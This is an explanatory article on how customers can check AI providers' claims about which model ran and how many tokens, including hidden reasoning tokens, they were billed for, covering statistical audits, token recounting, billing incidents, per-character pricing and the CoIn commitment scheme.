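# How users can verify AI providers' claims about computation they cannot see

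## What providers claim and what a user can observe

Inference verification is the problem of checking that an AI provider ran the computation it sold. Inference means running a trained model to get an answer, and a provider is any company that runs a model and sells access to it, whether or not it built the model. Most customers have little choice but to buy access. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) notes that few organisations have the chips, data and engineers that large language models (the systems behind ChatGPT and Claude) require. The customer sends text to an endpoint, a network address where the provider serves a named model, and gets back text and a bill, with no other view of what ran or what it cost.

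Verification is useful to providers too. A fault in the software that serves a model can make its answers worse without stopping them. In *DiFR*, Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) call for checks that would let a provider catch such faults before they reach many users.

### From prompt to invoice

Suppose a developer asks Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.2 for the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462, an example from Anthropic's developer guide *Thinking*. The request contains the model's name, the question, and usually a few settings, such as a limit on output length.

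The provider's software first splits the text into tokens, the units that a model reads and writes and that providers bill by. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives the rule of thumb that a token is about four characters of English, or three-quarters of a word. The software then runs a long calculation on the tokens using the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that make one model differ from another. The calculation produces a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one by a weighted random draw, called sampling, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation for the next token. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature zero, the software always picks the most probable token.

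The provider also chooses how precisely to store and compute these numbers. Cutting them from 16 bits each to 8 or 4, a form of quantization, saves money but sometimes lowers quality. A customer who knows about it may be happy with the trade-off.

Fable 5.2 is a reasoning model, so it writes out its reasoning before it answers. Developers never see that reasoning as the model wrote it. Anthropic returns an encrypted copy, which developers can send back in later turns of the conversation, and a summary written by a different model if they ask for one. The other large providers have similar arrangements, partly to stop competitors from copying their models. OpenAI does not show reasoning tokens but bills them as output. Google returns a summary but charges for the full reasoning.

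With the answer comes a usage report, the token counts on which the provider bases the bill. Anthropic's *Steering thinking* prints a sample with 25 input tokens and 348 output tokens, 312 of them hidden reasoning. If the question about 1071 and 462 had produced those counts, the bill would follow from the prices in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, which are $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens:

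- input: 25 × $8 / 1,000,000 = $0.0002
- output: 348 × $40 / 1,000,000 = $0.0139

The total is about 1.4 cents, and 88% of it is for text the developer cannot read. Only about 36 of the billed output tokens are left for the answer.

That proportion is not unusual. A sample report in OpenAI's *Reasoning models* has 1,024 reasoning tokens out of 1,186 output tokens. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured four OpenAI models in *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* and found between 25 and 46 reasoning tokens for every answer token. Those models are old now and the ratio surely depends on the task, but hidden text can make up most of what a customer buys.

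A cap on output limits how much a customer can be charged for it, since the cap covers hidden and visible tokens together. But OpenAI warns that a request may hit the cap while the model is still reasoning, in which case the customer pays for the input and the reasoning and gets no answer. It suggests that new users allow at least 25,000 tokens.

### The claims behind one response

Sun and colleagues divide providers' claims to customers into quality (which model did the work) and quantity (how much work it did). Finer categories are helpful because different checks apply to different claims.

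| Claim | What the user sees of it | Checks that bear on it |
|---|---|---|
| The named model and version answered | A model name in the response, and the answers themselves | Statistical comparison with a trusted copy; monitoring over time; re-running a sample; cryptographic proof; attested hardware |
| It ran at the stated precision and settings | Indirect effects on the answers, if any | The same, though a small change in precision is harder to detect from answers alone |
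| It did this much hidden reasoning | A token count, sometimes with a summary or an encrypted copy | Audits of hidden reasoning tokens |
| The request used this many tokens in all | Input and output totals, and the visible text | Recounting the visible text; audits for the rest |
| The charge follows the price list | The price list, the reported counts and the invoice | Arithmetic, if the counts are right |

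Users can fully check only the arithmetic in the bottom row, and that check assumes the reported counts are correct. Even the visible output can be hard to count. OpenAI says that some of its models generate formatting tokens that do not appear in the message and may not be listed separately in the usage report. The output count can therefore exceed the number of tokens in the visible text even when the report shows zero reasoning tokens.

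A model name describes only a small part of a computation. According to Karvonen and colleagues, a complete description would include the model's architecture and weights, the numerical precision, the sampling settings, and the seed, the starting number that fixes the random draws. Anyone with all of this could repeat the calculation and compare the results. The sample responses in Anthropic's guides include a model name and token counts but no field for precision or seed.

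Many developers reach a model through a reseller, a company that relays their requests to an upstream provider. Zhou and colleagues point out that these customers cannot verify what the reseller serves without some additional mechanism.

Sun and colleagues describe the resulting imbalance in information. The provider has the request, everything the model generated, and both the true and the reported counts. The user has only the request, the final output and the reported counts. The provider could therefore earn more by overstating the quantity, delivering lower quality than the customer paid for, or both. Sun and colleagues do not assume malice. Their argument shows that overcharging would be profitable and hard to detect, but it does not show that providers overcharge.

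### Service integrity

Zhou and colleagues turn these claims into a definition with two conditions, which they call service integrity. Write *x* for a request, *M* for the model the customer contracted for, and *S* for whatever the provider actually runs. Then for every request in the workload:

D(S(x), M(x)) ≤ ε  and  c(x) = π(τ(x))

The left-hand condition requires the outputs the customer gets to be statistically close to what the contracted model would have produced. S(x) and M(x) are each the probability distribution over all the texts that the system might generate for *x*, under the published sampling settings and with the hidden reasoning included. D measures how far apart the two distributions are, using a measure that the parties agree on in their contract. The tolerance ε allows for harmless numerical differences between machines.

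The right-hand condition is that the customer pays the published price for the tokens the service actually consumed. Here τ(x) is the number of tokens consumed on the request, π is the published pricing rule, and c(x) is the amount billed.

Substituting a cheaper model violates the condition on outputs, as does quantization that shifts the outputs by more than ε. Misreporting a token count violates the condition on money. A provider could also pad the bill by making its system generate useless hidden tokens and counting them correctly. This would meet the condition on money, because the bill would match the consumption, but it would violate the condition on outputs, because the contracted model would not have written that text. The definition therefore has to cover the hidden reasoning as well as the answer, because a padded bill would pass an audit that only confirmed the token count.

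The definition depends heavily on D and ε. If a contract sets neither, a customer who measures a real difference has no agreed threshold to compare it with, and no standard that Zhou and colleagues examined sets one from the customer's side. Individual answers also reveal little, because each is one of many a model could have given and looks much the same whichever model produced it. Zhou and colleagues conclude that a customer who sees only individual outputs cannot detect a breach of either condition.

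### Three kinds of evidence

What a check can establish depends on where its evidence comes from.

Some of what users can observe comes from sending requests. They can collect the answers, record how long they take and check whether they change from month to month. Some endpoints also return log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to its tokens. Anyone with an account can gather this evidence without the provider's agreement or knowledge. It is useful for checking which model is answering, but not for checking the bill for hidden reasoning. Zhou and colleagues found that statistical auditing of outputs cannot verify billing.

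Some evidence comes from the provider, such as the usage report, the model name and the summary of the reasoning. On its own, this evidence only restates the provider's claim. It is more convincing when the provider has to commit to its account in advance. A commitment is a short published value that binds its author to some data without revealing the data. In some schemes, the provider commits to a fingerprint of the model's internal calculations with each answer. An auditor can later re-run the request on a trusted copy of the model and check whether the fingerprint matches.

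Some evidence is outside the provider's control. If a model's weights are public, a customer can run a trusted copy and compare the outputs. A cryptographic proof of the computation also qualifies, because anyone can check it by calculation. So does an attestation, which is a statement signed by the processor about the software it is running. The provider still has to cooperate in producing a proof or an attestation, but it cannot get a false one accepted unless the cryptography or the hardware fails.

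Most users can observe only how a service behaves. Zhou and colleagues reviewed 50 published defences against various attacks on AI services. Customers or application developers could deploy 20 of them without the provider's help, and none of those 20 used cryptographic or hardware protection. For service integrity, they found only one method that a customer can run alone, a statistical comparison called model equality testing.

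A user who finds evidence that something differs learns little about the cause. Karvonen and colleagues recount a bug in Anthropic's service that went unnoticed for weeks. It kept the software from choosing the most probable tokens, so some replies to English prompts contained Thai or Chinese characters, and some code had obvious syntax errors. A customer looking at that output might reasonably have suspected a cheaper model, but the error was unintentional.

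Other differences come from changes that the provider has documented. OpenAI's *Pricing* lists model aliases that OpenAI says it will point to newer models as they come out. Anthropic documents that if a developer switches reasoning on or off partway through a turn that uses tools, the service drops the reasoning for that request without returning an error. Someone who hadn't read that page would see only a faster, less thorough answer, as they would after an undisclosed downgrade. A detected difference is a good reason to ask the provider about it, but it may have an ordinary explanation.

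### Why identical requests give different answers

A model does not always give the same output for the same input, even with random sampling turned off, which makes it harder to compare an endpoint with a trusted copy.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* is the standard demonstration that a model can answer the same prompt differently even at temperature zero. The lab sent "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at that setting to Qwen3-235B, a model with public weights. It got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. After that, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City".

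This happens because computers round numbers to a limited number of digits, so the order of an addition can change its result. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it returns 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, but if it subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ before adding 0.1, it returns 0.1. A server handles requests from many customers in batches, and the batch size, which depends on how busy the server is, affects the order in which the chips add numbers. Other people's traffic can therefore change the last digits of a token's probability. This usually doesn't affect the output, but when two candidate tokens are almost tied, it can change which one the model picks, and everything the model writes afterwards builds on that choice.

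This affects reasoning models more. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* shows how small rounding differences in early tokens grow into different chains of reasoning, and finds that the number and version of the chips affect the output, as does the batch size. Sun and colleagues note that identical prompts can use different numbers of reasoning tokens across runs, so an honest provider may charge different amounts for the same question.

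Engineers can remove much of the variation. Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the routines so that batch size no longer affects the order of addition, and all 1,000 answers came out identical. In a separate test on a smaller model, the new routines took 42 seconds to do a job that had taken 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports a smaller slowdown, about 34%. But identical answers are guaranteed only while the hardware and software stay the same. Providers run several kinds of chip and their own custom code, so Karvonen and colleagues expect verifiers to keep needing statistics.

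### False alarms and missed cases

A statistical check compares an endpoint's outputs with those of a reference model, a trusted copy of the model the provider claims to serve. The verifier scores how much the outputs differ and flags the endpoint if the score exceeds a threshold. Karvonen and colleagues set the threshold by running configurations known to be acceptable, including some on different types of chip, and measuring how much their outputs differ from the reference.

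At any threshold, the test will flag some honest endpoints and miss some real deviations. Its false-alarm rate is the share of honest endpoints it flags, and its power is the probability that it flags a real deviation.

Suppose that 950 of 1,000 endpoints run the advertised model and 50 run a cheaper one. A test with a 2% false-alarm rate and 80% power would wrongly flag 19 of the 950 and catch 40 of the 50 substitutions. About one in three of the 59 flags would be wrong, and 10 substitutions would go unnoticed. An auditor could reduce false alarms by requiring an endpoint to fail twice. If the two tests were independent, the expected number of false alarms would drop below one, but the test would catch only 32 substitutions instead of 40. Independence is an optimistic assumption, because an endpoint running the advertised model on unusual hardware may fail every time for the same reason.

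A power of 80% is realistic for a test that a customer can run. Zhou and colleagues report that model equality testing detected a range of distortions with a median power of 77.4%, using an average of ten samples per prompt. False alarms are arguably the bigger worry. Sun and colleagues make a low false-alarm rate a design principle because, they argue, wrongly accusing honest providers would undermine trust in the audits. False alarms also make up a larger share of flags as cheating gets rarer. If only 10 of the 1,000 endpoints ran the wrong model, a single round of the same test would flag about 20 endpoints running the right model and 8 running the wrong one.

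## Checking a token bill when the text is visible

Customers who keep their own records can check much of a token bill without statistics. These checks work best when the customer can see all the text, so the next section covers hidden reasoning.

### Keeping a second record

Every response comes with a usage report, and the simplest precaution is to save it. A useful log holds the time of each request, the model name, everything the customer's software sent and received, the reported token counts, and whether the request succeeded. At the end of the month, the customer adds up the reported counts, applies the price list and compares the total with the invoice. This can expose a duplicate charge, a charge for a request nobody made, or a price that differs from the contract, but not a wrong token count, because the log and the invoice would contain the same error.

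To check the token counts, the customer has to recount the text with a tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Each family of models has its own. Developers who release a model's weights normally release its tokenizer too, and OpenAI publishes a tokenizer library called tiktoken. If a provider keeps its tokenizer private, the customer can only estimate the count with a similar one.

A first recount of input tokens usually comes out far below the billed number, even when the bill is accurate, because the words a person types are a small part of what the model reads. The developer's software or the provider adds a system prompt (standing instructions that come before the conversation), definitions of the tools the model may use, and formatting that the customer may never see. The software also resends the earlier conversation with every call, because the model keeps nothing from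 one call to the next.

The resent text adds up quickly. Suppose a developer types a 200-token request to a coding agent, a program that lets a model use tools over many steps. The system prompt and tool definitions add another 3,000 tokens. The agent calls the model five times, and after each of the first four calls it adds 1,100 tokens of model output and tool results to the conversation. The five inputs are 3,200, 4,300, 5,400, 6,500 and 7,600 tokens, so the developer pays for 27,000 input tokens in total.

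Providers often store repeated context in a cache and charge a lower rate for reading it back. To predict the price, the customer would also need to know how many of the 27,000 tokens the provider counted as cached, which is often impossible to work out from outside. A recount that includes the resent context should still come much closer to the reported token count. A small, steady gap on every request probably comes from hidden formatting.

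### Billing errors on record

In June 2026 The Information reported an estimate that AI providers had overcharged companies by about $1.7 million. According to Outlook Business's summary of the report, the estimate came from Vaudit, a start-up that audits AI bills, and covered $34 million of invoices to 60 companies between March and June 2026. Panasonic, HP and Honda were among those affected. Most of the problems involved Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, though Vaudit also flagged OpenAI invoices. Anthropic and OpenAI denied that billing errors were occurring and said they had seen no evidence for the claims.

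Vaudit's head of product, Deepak Kumar, describes how the firm checks token bills in *AI Billing Reconciliation* (2026). Vaudit takes request-level logs from the customer's own systems, recounts the tokens with what Kumar says are the provider's tokenizers, and compares the results with the provider's billing data and the contracted rates. The errors it reports include full charges for responses that stopped partway, cached input billed at the price of new input, and charges for a different model from the one that answered.

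Vaudit has a commercial interest in finding errors because it charges 30% of the money it recovers for these audits. The 60 companies are also unlikely to be typical, since a company that already distrusts its bill is more likely to let an auditor look at it.

It is also unclear how much of the $1.7 million was strictly billing error. Outlook Business attributes the overcharges to agents that kept retrying failed tasks without the customer noticing. Kumar agrees that such retries are the most common pattern, but says Vaudit doesn't file claims for them because the provider did the work. He says the largest share came from providers' faults, and points to a cluster of routing errors in April 2026. He says Anthropic later confirmed a routing issue in that period.

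The best evidence for the estimate is that providers credited back about 80% of the contested charges, although they can also refund large customers to keep their goodwill. An error rate of 5% is plausible for the bills Vaudit saw, but it would be a poor guide to how much customers in general are overcharged.

Other errors are better documented because the provider acknowledged them. For about twelve hours in July 2025, OpenAI double-charged some pay-as-you-go and prepaid accounts. Some balances went negative, and those accounts could not make further requests until OpenAI corrected the balances. In July 2026, Anthropic billed a developer $16.6 million while the usage dashboard showed $0.00, according to *Anthropic’s Terrifying Billing Glitch Charged A Software Developer $16.6 Million* (Sohail, 2026). Anthropic blamed a fault in its billing system and said it had never taken the money, according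 to *后续：Anthropic 回应 1662 万美元 AI 天价账单，计费系统 Bug 导致* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家.

A customer would notice a $16.6 million bill without a log, but a log helps with smaller errors. *I've been waiting over a month for Anthropic support to respond* (2026) is a customer's account of receiving 16 invoices of $10 to $13 each, about $180 in all, over three days in March 2026 while away sailing. The session history on the customer's laptop showed no sessions on the first two days and two tiny ones on the third. This gave the customer something specific to dispute, but a local log can't rule out that someone else was using the account, and this is only the customer's side of the story.

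Getting a provider to respond to a billing error can be harder than finding it. After a billing bug in Claude Code in April 2026, a team member who posts as trq_ promised everyone affected a full refund and extra credit worth a month's subscription. In the same post, the team member admitted that the support process had no good way to pass such a complex bug to engineers.

Resellers add another set of billing records to check. *The More It Says, the More You Pay* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit of resellers that found billing deviations of up to 62.8%. An agent working through a reseller may make hundreds of calls that no person approved individually, and the evidence for each call is spread across several companies.

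*Where Did My Tokens Go?* (Du, Feng and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the provider sign a receipt when it accepts a call, and that the companies passing the call along jointly sign each handoff. The customer can then match the receipts to the calls it authorised and catch a bill that counts one receipt twice. Handoff records submitted separately from the bill can reveal a call that the bill left out. The system works only if the provider agrees to sign. In tests with five models, it added 54 to 66 milliseconds of processing to each request and kept throughput at 94% or more of its normal level.

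### One text can have several token counts

Even a perfect log and a public tokenizer can't settle every dispute, because the same text can be split into tokens in more than one way. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that answers "Damascus". It might produce two tokens, "Dam" and "ascus", or four, "Da", "ma", "s" and "cus". The customer sees the same word either way but pays twice as much for four tokens.

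A tokenizer always splits a given text into the same tokens, called the canonical tokenization. Models learn from text split this way, but they generate one token at a time and sometimes build a word from different tokens. A user who recounts the text with the tokenizer therefore gets the canonical count, which may differ from the number of tokens the model generated.

Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2025), in *Tokenization Multiplicity Leads to Arbitrary Price Variation in LLM-as-a-service*, measured how often a model gives replies with identical text but different token counts. They sent each prompt 100 times to models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and to two with public weights, asking them to translate, spell-check or rephrase short passages from Wikipedia. In one case, Qwen2.5-7B translated a sentence about a Brazilian river into the same German sentence twice, once in 26 tokens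 and once in 28, which would cost 7.7% more.

When replying in German, every model except Google's produced identical texts with different token counts in at least one of the three tasks. In these cases, the version with the most tokens cost up to 15% more than the one with the fewest. Such differences were more common in languages with fewer speakers online. In Turkish and Swahili, one OpenAI model produced identical texts at different prices for at least 7% of prompts. The differences don't necessarily cancel out in long replies, because a model that has split a word in an unusual way tends to split it the same way again.

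A customer who counts 26 tokens and pays for 28 may have been billed correctly, or the provider may have generated 26 and reported 28. The text is the same in both cases, so the customer can't tell which happened by recounting.

Chatzi and colleagues propose removing this ambiguity with canonical generation, which blocks any token that would make the output depart from the canonical split. In their tests, models performed about as well and ran about as fast as they did without it. If a provider adopted the method and published its tokenizer, a customer's recount of the visible text should match the bill exactly.

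### Why per-token prices reward longer reports

Artola Velasco and colleagues use a principal-agent model to analyse the temptation this creates for providers. Economists commonly use such models when one party (the principal) pays another (the agent) for work it can't fully observe. Here the customer is the principal and the provider is the agent. In contract theory the principal usually designs the contract, but in this market the provider sets the terms.

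In the model, the provider generates a sequence of tokens *t* and reports a sequence *t̃*, which may be different but must spell the same text. Its profit on the reply is:

U = r(t̃) − c(t) − k(t)

Here r(t̃) is the price of the reported tokens, c(t) is the energy cost of generating the real ones, and k(t) is the cost of working out what to report. An honest provider reports *t*, so k(t) is zero.

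With a fixed price per token, the provider's revenue r(t̃) is that price times the number of tokens it reports. The generation cost depends only on what the model actually produced, so reporting more tokens raises revenue without raising that cost. The customer values the text, which is the same either way, and so has no reason to notice the extra tokens.

Competition can make overreporting tokens more tempting. Suppose an honest provider charges $10 per million tokens. A dishonest rival serving the same model could advertise $8 and report 25% more tokens than it generated. It would earn as much on each reply as the honest provider, and its lower advertised price would attract more customers.

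One possible remedy is to make providers publish the probability of each token they report, so that customers can challenge an implausible split. Artola Velasco and colleagues prove that this makes cheating harder, because finding the longest split that still looks plausible is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case quickly. But a provider can profit without finding the longest split, and in their experiments with small public models, profitable over-reporting was still feasible.

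Providers have a reason not to do this, since one that was caught would be in breach of its own terms and would lose customers. But Artola Velasco and colleagues argue that companies have cheated before where buyers couldn't check quality or quantity, as carmakers did with emissions data, and that the market includes many small providers with less reputation to protect. Like the argument by Sun and colleagues, this is a good reason to check bills but does not show that any provider has cheated.

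### An audit over many replies

A single surplus token proves nothing, but a surplus that keeps appearing does. *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models*, by Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez (2025), sets out a test that adds up the evidence reply by reply. It works as follows:

1. The auditor sends a prompt and receives a text and a reported token count.
2. The auditor estimates how many tokens the model would use, on average, to write exactly that text. To do this, the auditor runs a copy of the model and blocks every token that would depart from the text. Each run spells out the same words, sometimes in different pieces. Blocking tokens distorts the odds, so the auditor weights the runs to correct for it and combines them into an unbiased estimate. The experiments used about seven runs per reply.
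3. The auditor subtracts the estimate from the reported count. The result is the excess, E, which is negative if the reply used fewer tokens than expected.
4. The auditor updates a running score, M, which starts at 1. The new score is M(1 + λE), where λ is a small positive number that sets how strongly each reply counts.
5. If M rises above 1/α, the auditor flags the provider. Here α is the highest false-alarm rate the auditor will accept. For α = 0.05, the threshold is 20.

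The score behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with $1 and keeps betting that the provider over-reports. If the provider is honest, the excess averages zero, so the bets are fair and the score is what mathematicians call a martingale. A gambler who makes only fair bets and never goes into debt has at most a 5% chance of ever turning $1 into $20. The auditor can therefore check the score after every reply and stop at any time without raising the false-alarm rate above 5%, provided λ is small enough that the score never goes negative.

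To see how fast the evidence builds, suppose λ is 0.1 and every reply has exactly one excess token. The score then grows by 10% with each reply. It is 2.6 after 10 replies, 6.7 after 20 and 19.2 after 31, and it passes 20 after 32. With two excess tokens per reply, it would pass 20 after 17 replies.

Real replies are noisier, which slows the test down. If the excess alternated between three tokens and minus one, the average would still be one, but the score would take 37 replies to cross 20. If an honest provider's excess alternated between one and minus one, the score would go from 1 to 1.1, then to 0.99, and continue to drift slowly down.

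Artola Velasco and colleagues tried the test on simulated providers serving three models with public weights, Llama-3.2-1B, Ministral-8B and Gemma-3-1B. The prompts came from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models. The researchers chose λ separately for each model by measuring the excess on 400 honest replies, which gave 0.07 for Llama, 0.13 for Ministral and 0.19 for Gemma.

The test raised no false alarms in 150 audits of an honest provider for each model, with up to 100 replies per audit. When the simulated provider over-reported, the test caught it after fewer than about 70 replies, and larger overcharges took fewer replies to catch. At seven runs per reply, an audit of 70 replies needs about 490 runs of the model, which takes little compute for models this small but would take considerably more for a large one.

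The theory behind the test covers any pattern of over-reporting that keeps the text the same and stays constant over time. If a provider became more cautious during the audit, detection would take longer, though the customer would lose less. The auditor can also use old bills if customers saved their prompts, replies and token counts and share them, so a provider that stopped over-reporting when the audit began could still fail it.

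The main obstacle is getting access to the model's next-token probabilities, which the auditor needs for the test. Anyone with the right hardware can compute them for a model with public weights, but the provider of a closed model has to give the auditor access, voluntarily or because a regulator requires it. Approximate probabilities may be good enough, since the test performed similarly with them in experiments.

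The auditor also has to know that the provider is serving the named model, because another model might split the same text differently. The auditor must allow for formatting tokens that never appear in the reply, too. Otherwise, if a provider honestly billed for one on every reply, the test would count it as a steady excess and eventually flag the provider. So far the results come only from simulations. More generally, Hoque, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Token Inflation* that a provider can evade token audits that rely on records it supplies itself.

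### Charging by the character

A different way of pricing could remove a provider's incentive to inflate the token count, so users would not have to catch it. In *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?*, Artola Velasco and colleagues argue for charging by the character. They prove that, if the price of a reply is the sum of the prices of its tokens, the incentive to misreport how the reply was split into tokens disappears only when each token's price is the sum of the prices of its characters.

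If two ways of splitting the same text into tokens had different prices, the provider could gain by reporting the more expensive split whenever the model produced the cheaper one. Removing this incentive requires every split of a text to cost the same. One possible split is into single characters, so the price of any text must equal the sum of the prices of its characters. If every character costs the same, the bill is the number of characters times that price.

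Visible text also helps the customer because anyone can count its characters without a tokenizer. "Damascus" has eight characters no matter which tokens the model used to produce it.

To switch to per-character pricing, a provider would multiply its price per token by the average number of tokens per character in its replies. At $40 per million output tokens, and using OpenAI's rule of thumb of four characters per token, the equivalent price is $10 per million characters.

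The provider's average margin would stay about the same, but the margin on each reply would vary, because costs still depend on tokens. Suppose the provider in this example spends $32 to generate a million tokens, which leaves an average margin of 20%. It breaks even on replies that average 3.2 characters per token. At five characters per token it takes in $50 per million tokens, and at two it takes in $20 and loses $12.

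In tests with Llama-3.2-1B, Artola Velasco and colleagues found that a provider with a 20% margin under per-token prices would still profit on 92.4% of replies after switching to per-character prices. With a 60% margin, it would still profit on 94.1%. The losses fell on replies with few characters per token, such as those in languages other than English.

Speakers of those languages now pay more for the same content because tokenizers tend to cut their text into more pieces. The ICML 2026 summary of *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* lists a partial correction of this disparity as a side benefit of charging by the character. Providers would have to absorb the cost, raise prices for everyone, or charge more for characters from some scripts. The proof allows the last option, but it would undo some of the benefit. Chatzi and colleagues think uneven margins may discourage providers from adopting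 the scheme. But a provider would gain by developing tokenizers that fit more text into each token, which would also save energy.

Charging by the character removes only the incentive to misreport how a text was split into tokens. A provider could still substitute a cheaper model for the one named, and customers can't count the characters of reasoning they never see. Providers would also still earn more from longer answers. Chen and colleagues showed that a provider could covertly make a model write much longer answers with little loss of accuracy. Both the token count and the character count would then be correct.

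Chen and colleagues also built an audit that uses an ordinary account to detect undisclosed changes that make answers longer. In tests on four models with public weights, it had an average detection rate of 85.1%, with false alarms below 2%. It flagged 7 of the 15 commercial services they tested. A flag doesn't establish a motive, because they count even changes that a provider believes make answers better.

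## Auditing reasoning tokens that are billed but not shown

Customers can't count reasoning tokens they never receive, so they have to rely on the number in the usage report. Two published auditing methods, CoIn and PALACE, try to check that number without revealing the text. Both come from the same research group at the University of Maryland and need some help from the provider.

### What customers get and what they pay for

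OpenAI, Anthropic and Google differ slightly in what they offer in place of the original reasoning:

| Provider | Readable summary | Encrypted reasoning | What the customer can set |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Only on request | Comes by default when OpenAI does not store the response | Effort level, cap on output |
| Anthropic | Only on request for newer models | Comes with every block of reasoning | Effort level, cap on output |
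| Google | Optional, and sometimes empty | Comes with every step of reasoning | Thinking level or budget |

Users cannot always get even a summary of the reasoning. OpenAI may require organisations to be verified before they can get summaries from its latest models. According to Google's *Gemini thinking*, a summary may be empty if the model did too little reasoning. Asking the model directly may not help either. Anthropic warns that several Claude models may refuse to repeat their internal reasoning in an answer.

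None of this changes the bill, since all three providers charge for the full reasoning at the output rate. Anthropic adds the summary for free, but on recent models it charges for some reasoning more than once, because reasoning from earlier turns stays in the conversation and counts as input on later requests. At Fable 5.2's prices, 3,000 reasoning tokens cost 12 cents when the model writes them and another 2.4 cents each time they count as input, before any caching discount. This is another reason a customer's recount of the input may fall short of the bill.

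Customers can only roughly control how much a model reasons. Anthropic describes its effort setting as "soft guidance", and customers can't turn reasoning off on its Fable 5.2 or on OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Google Cloud lists four thinking levels for Gemini 3.6 Flash, from minimal to high. These levels apply to the raw reasoning, so a short summary of that reasoning doesn't mean that a limit worked.

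The cap on output is strict, but at Anthropic it applies to each request separately. An agent that makes 20 requests with a cap of 25,000 tokens each could use up to 500,000 output tokens, which would cost $20 on Fable 5.2. In its pro mode, OpenAI does more work on each answer and bills for all of it.

The amount of hidden text depends heavily on the task. Sun and colleagues measured 25 to 46 reasoning tokens per answer token in OpenAI's models, which is at the high end. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) includes a usage report for a word problem about a ship, in which OpenAI's o4-mini used 2,624 reasoning tokens and 326 answer tokens, a ratio of about eight to one.

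*Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) reports a lower ratio for legal analysis. An OpenAI model assessed 22 cases from the European Court of Human Rights under three sets of instructions. It averaged 1,700 to 3,500 reasoning tokens and 1,000 to 1,300 visible tokens per case, depending on the instructions. A customer therefore can't use the usual ratio for one kind of work to judge the bill for another.

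### Why providers hide the reasoning

Providers hide reasoning tokens partly to prevent distillation, which means training a model on the output of a stronger one. OpenAI removes earlier reasoning from a conversation if the customer moves to a less capable model or another organisation, and describes this as one of its safeguards against distillation.

Providers also cite safety. OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* gives it as the reason for showing only summaries, and Anthropic says summaries prevent misuse. Hoque and colleagues explain that attackers could use visible reasoning to get around a model's safety mechanisms, and that the intermediate steps could leak users' private information.

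Providers also have practical reasons to hide reasoning. *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* notes that raw reasoning is long and messy, with false starts and occasional errors that could overwhelm a reader. Hiding it lets developers change the system without changing what customers see.

These are good reasons for not sending customers the full text, but weaker reasons for refusing an independent check of the token count, which providers already disclose. An auditor bound to secrecy could in principle read the reasoning and count the tokens, although users might object on privacy grounds and the provider would have to trust the auditor not to leak anything. CoIn and PALACE are attempts to check the count without giving an auditor the full reasoning.

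### What a summary can tell a user

A summary of the reasoning can help a user understand an answer, for example by showing which method the model used or that it misread the question. It is much less useful for checking a bill, because it doesn't show how long the reasoning was.

Anthropic's sample summary for the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462 has five short lines, which name the method, list three divisions and give the result. The summary might look the same whether the model wrote those steps once in 60 tokens or used 3,000 tokens to check them and try other methods.

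Users also can't tell how accurate a summary is, because they have no readable original to compare it with. Only the provider can decrypt the encrypted copy.

A missing summary doesn't mean the model did no reasoning. In the study of human rights cases, the summary was empty in 50%, 20% and 7% of cases under the three sets of instructions, even though OpenAI billed those calls for thousands of reasoning tokens. The researchers did not evaluate the summaries because they considered them at most a compressed and possibly unfaithful version of the reasoning.

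### CoIn: committing to the hidden tokens

*CoIn* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the provider commit to its hidden reasoning and then reveal a random sample of it to an auditor. The method uses two standard tools, embeddings and hash functions. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text, so that texts with similar meanings have similar numbers. A hash function turns any data into a short code. Changing the data changes the code, and finding other data with the same code is practically impossible.

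An audit has six steps:

1. The provider splits the reasoning into blocks of, for example, 256 tokens.
2. It computes an embedding for every token and every block, using an embedding model that the auditor chose. A token's embedding joined to its block's embedding is the token's fingerprint.
3. It hashes all the fingerprints, combines the hashes in a hash tree, and sends the auditor the single hash at the top, called the root.
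4. If a customer questions the bill, the provider opens a random sample, by default 10% of the tokens in each of 30% of the blocks. The auditor checks the sampled fingerprints against the root.
5. Two small classifiers give the sample scores between 0 and 1. One judges whether the sampled tokens fit the block they came from, and the other judges whether the block is relevant to the answer.
6. If the scores are high enough, the provider passes. If not, it opens another block, and the auditor scores the sample again. A provider that runs out of blocks without passing gets a flag, and the customer can ask to see the original reasoning.

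The hash tree lets the auditor check a few tokens without seeing the rest. Suppose the reasoning has only four tokens. The provider hashes their fingerprints to get A, B, C and D. It then hashes them in pairs, where H is the hash function:

```
              root = H(P, Q)
             /              \
       P = H(A, B)      Q = H(C, D)
        /      \          /      \
       A        B        C        D
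```

To check the third token, the auditor needs its fingerprint and the hashes D and P. The auditor hashes the fingerprint to get C, combines C with D to get Q, and combines P with Q to get the root. If the result matches the root that the provider sent earlier, the fingerprint is the one the provider committed to. A different fingerprint would change C, and therefore Q and the root.

Each check stays small even for long reasoning, because doubling the number of tokens adds only one hash. With 4,096 tokens, the provider sends 12 hashes for each token it opens. Sun and colleagues found that building the tree takes little computing time, and the work can run on ordinary processors that often sit idle in AI servers.

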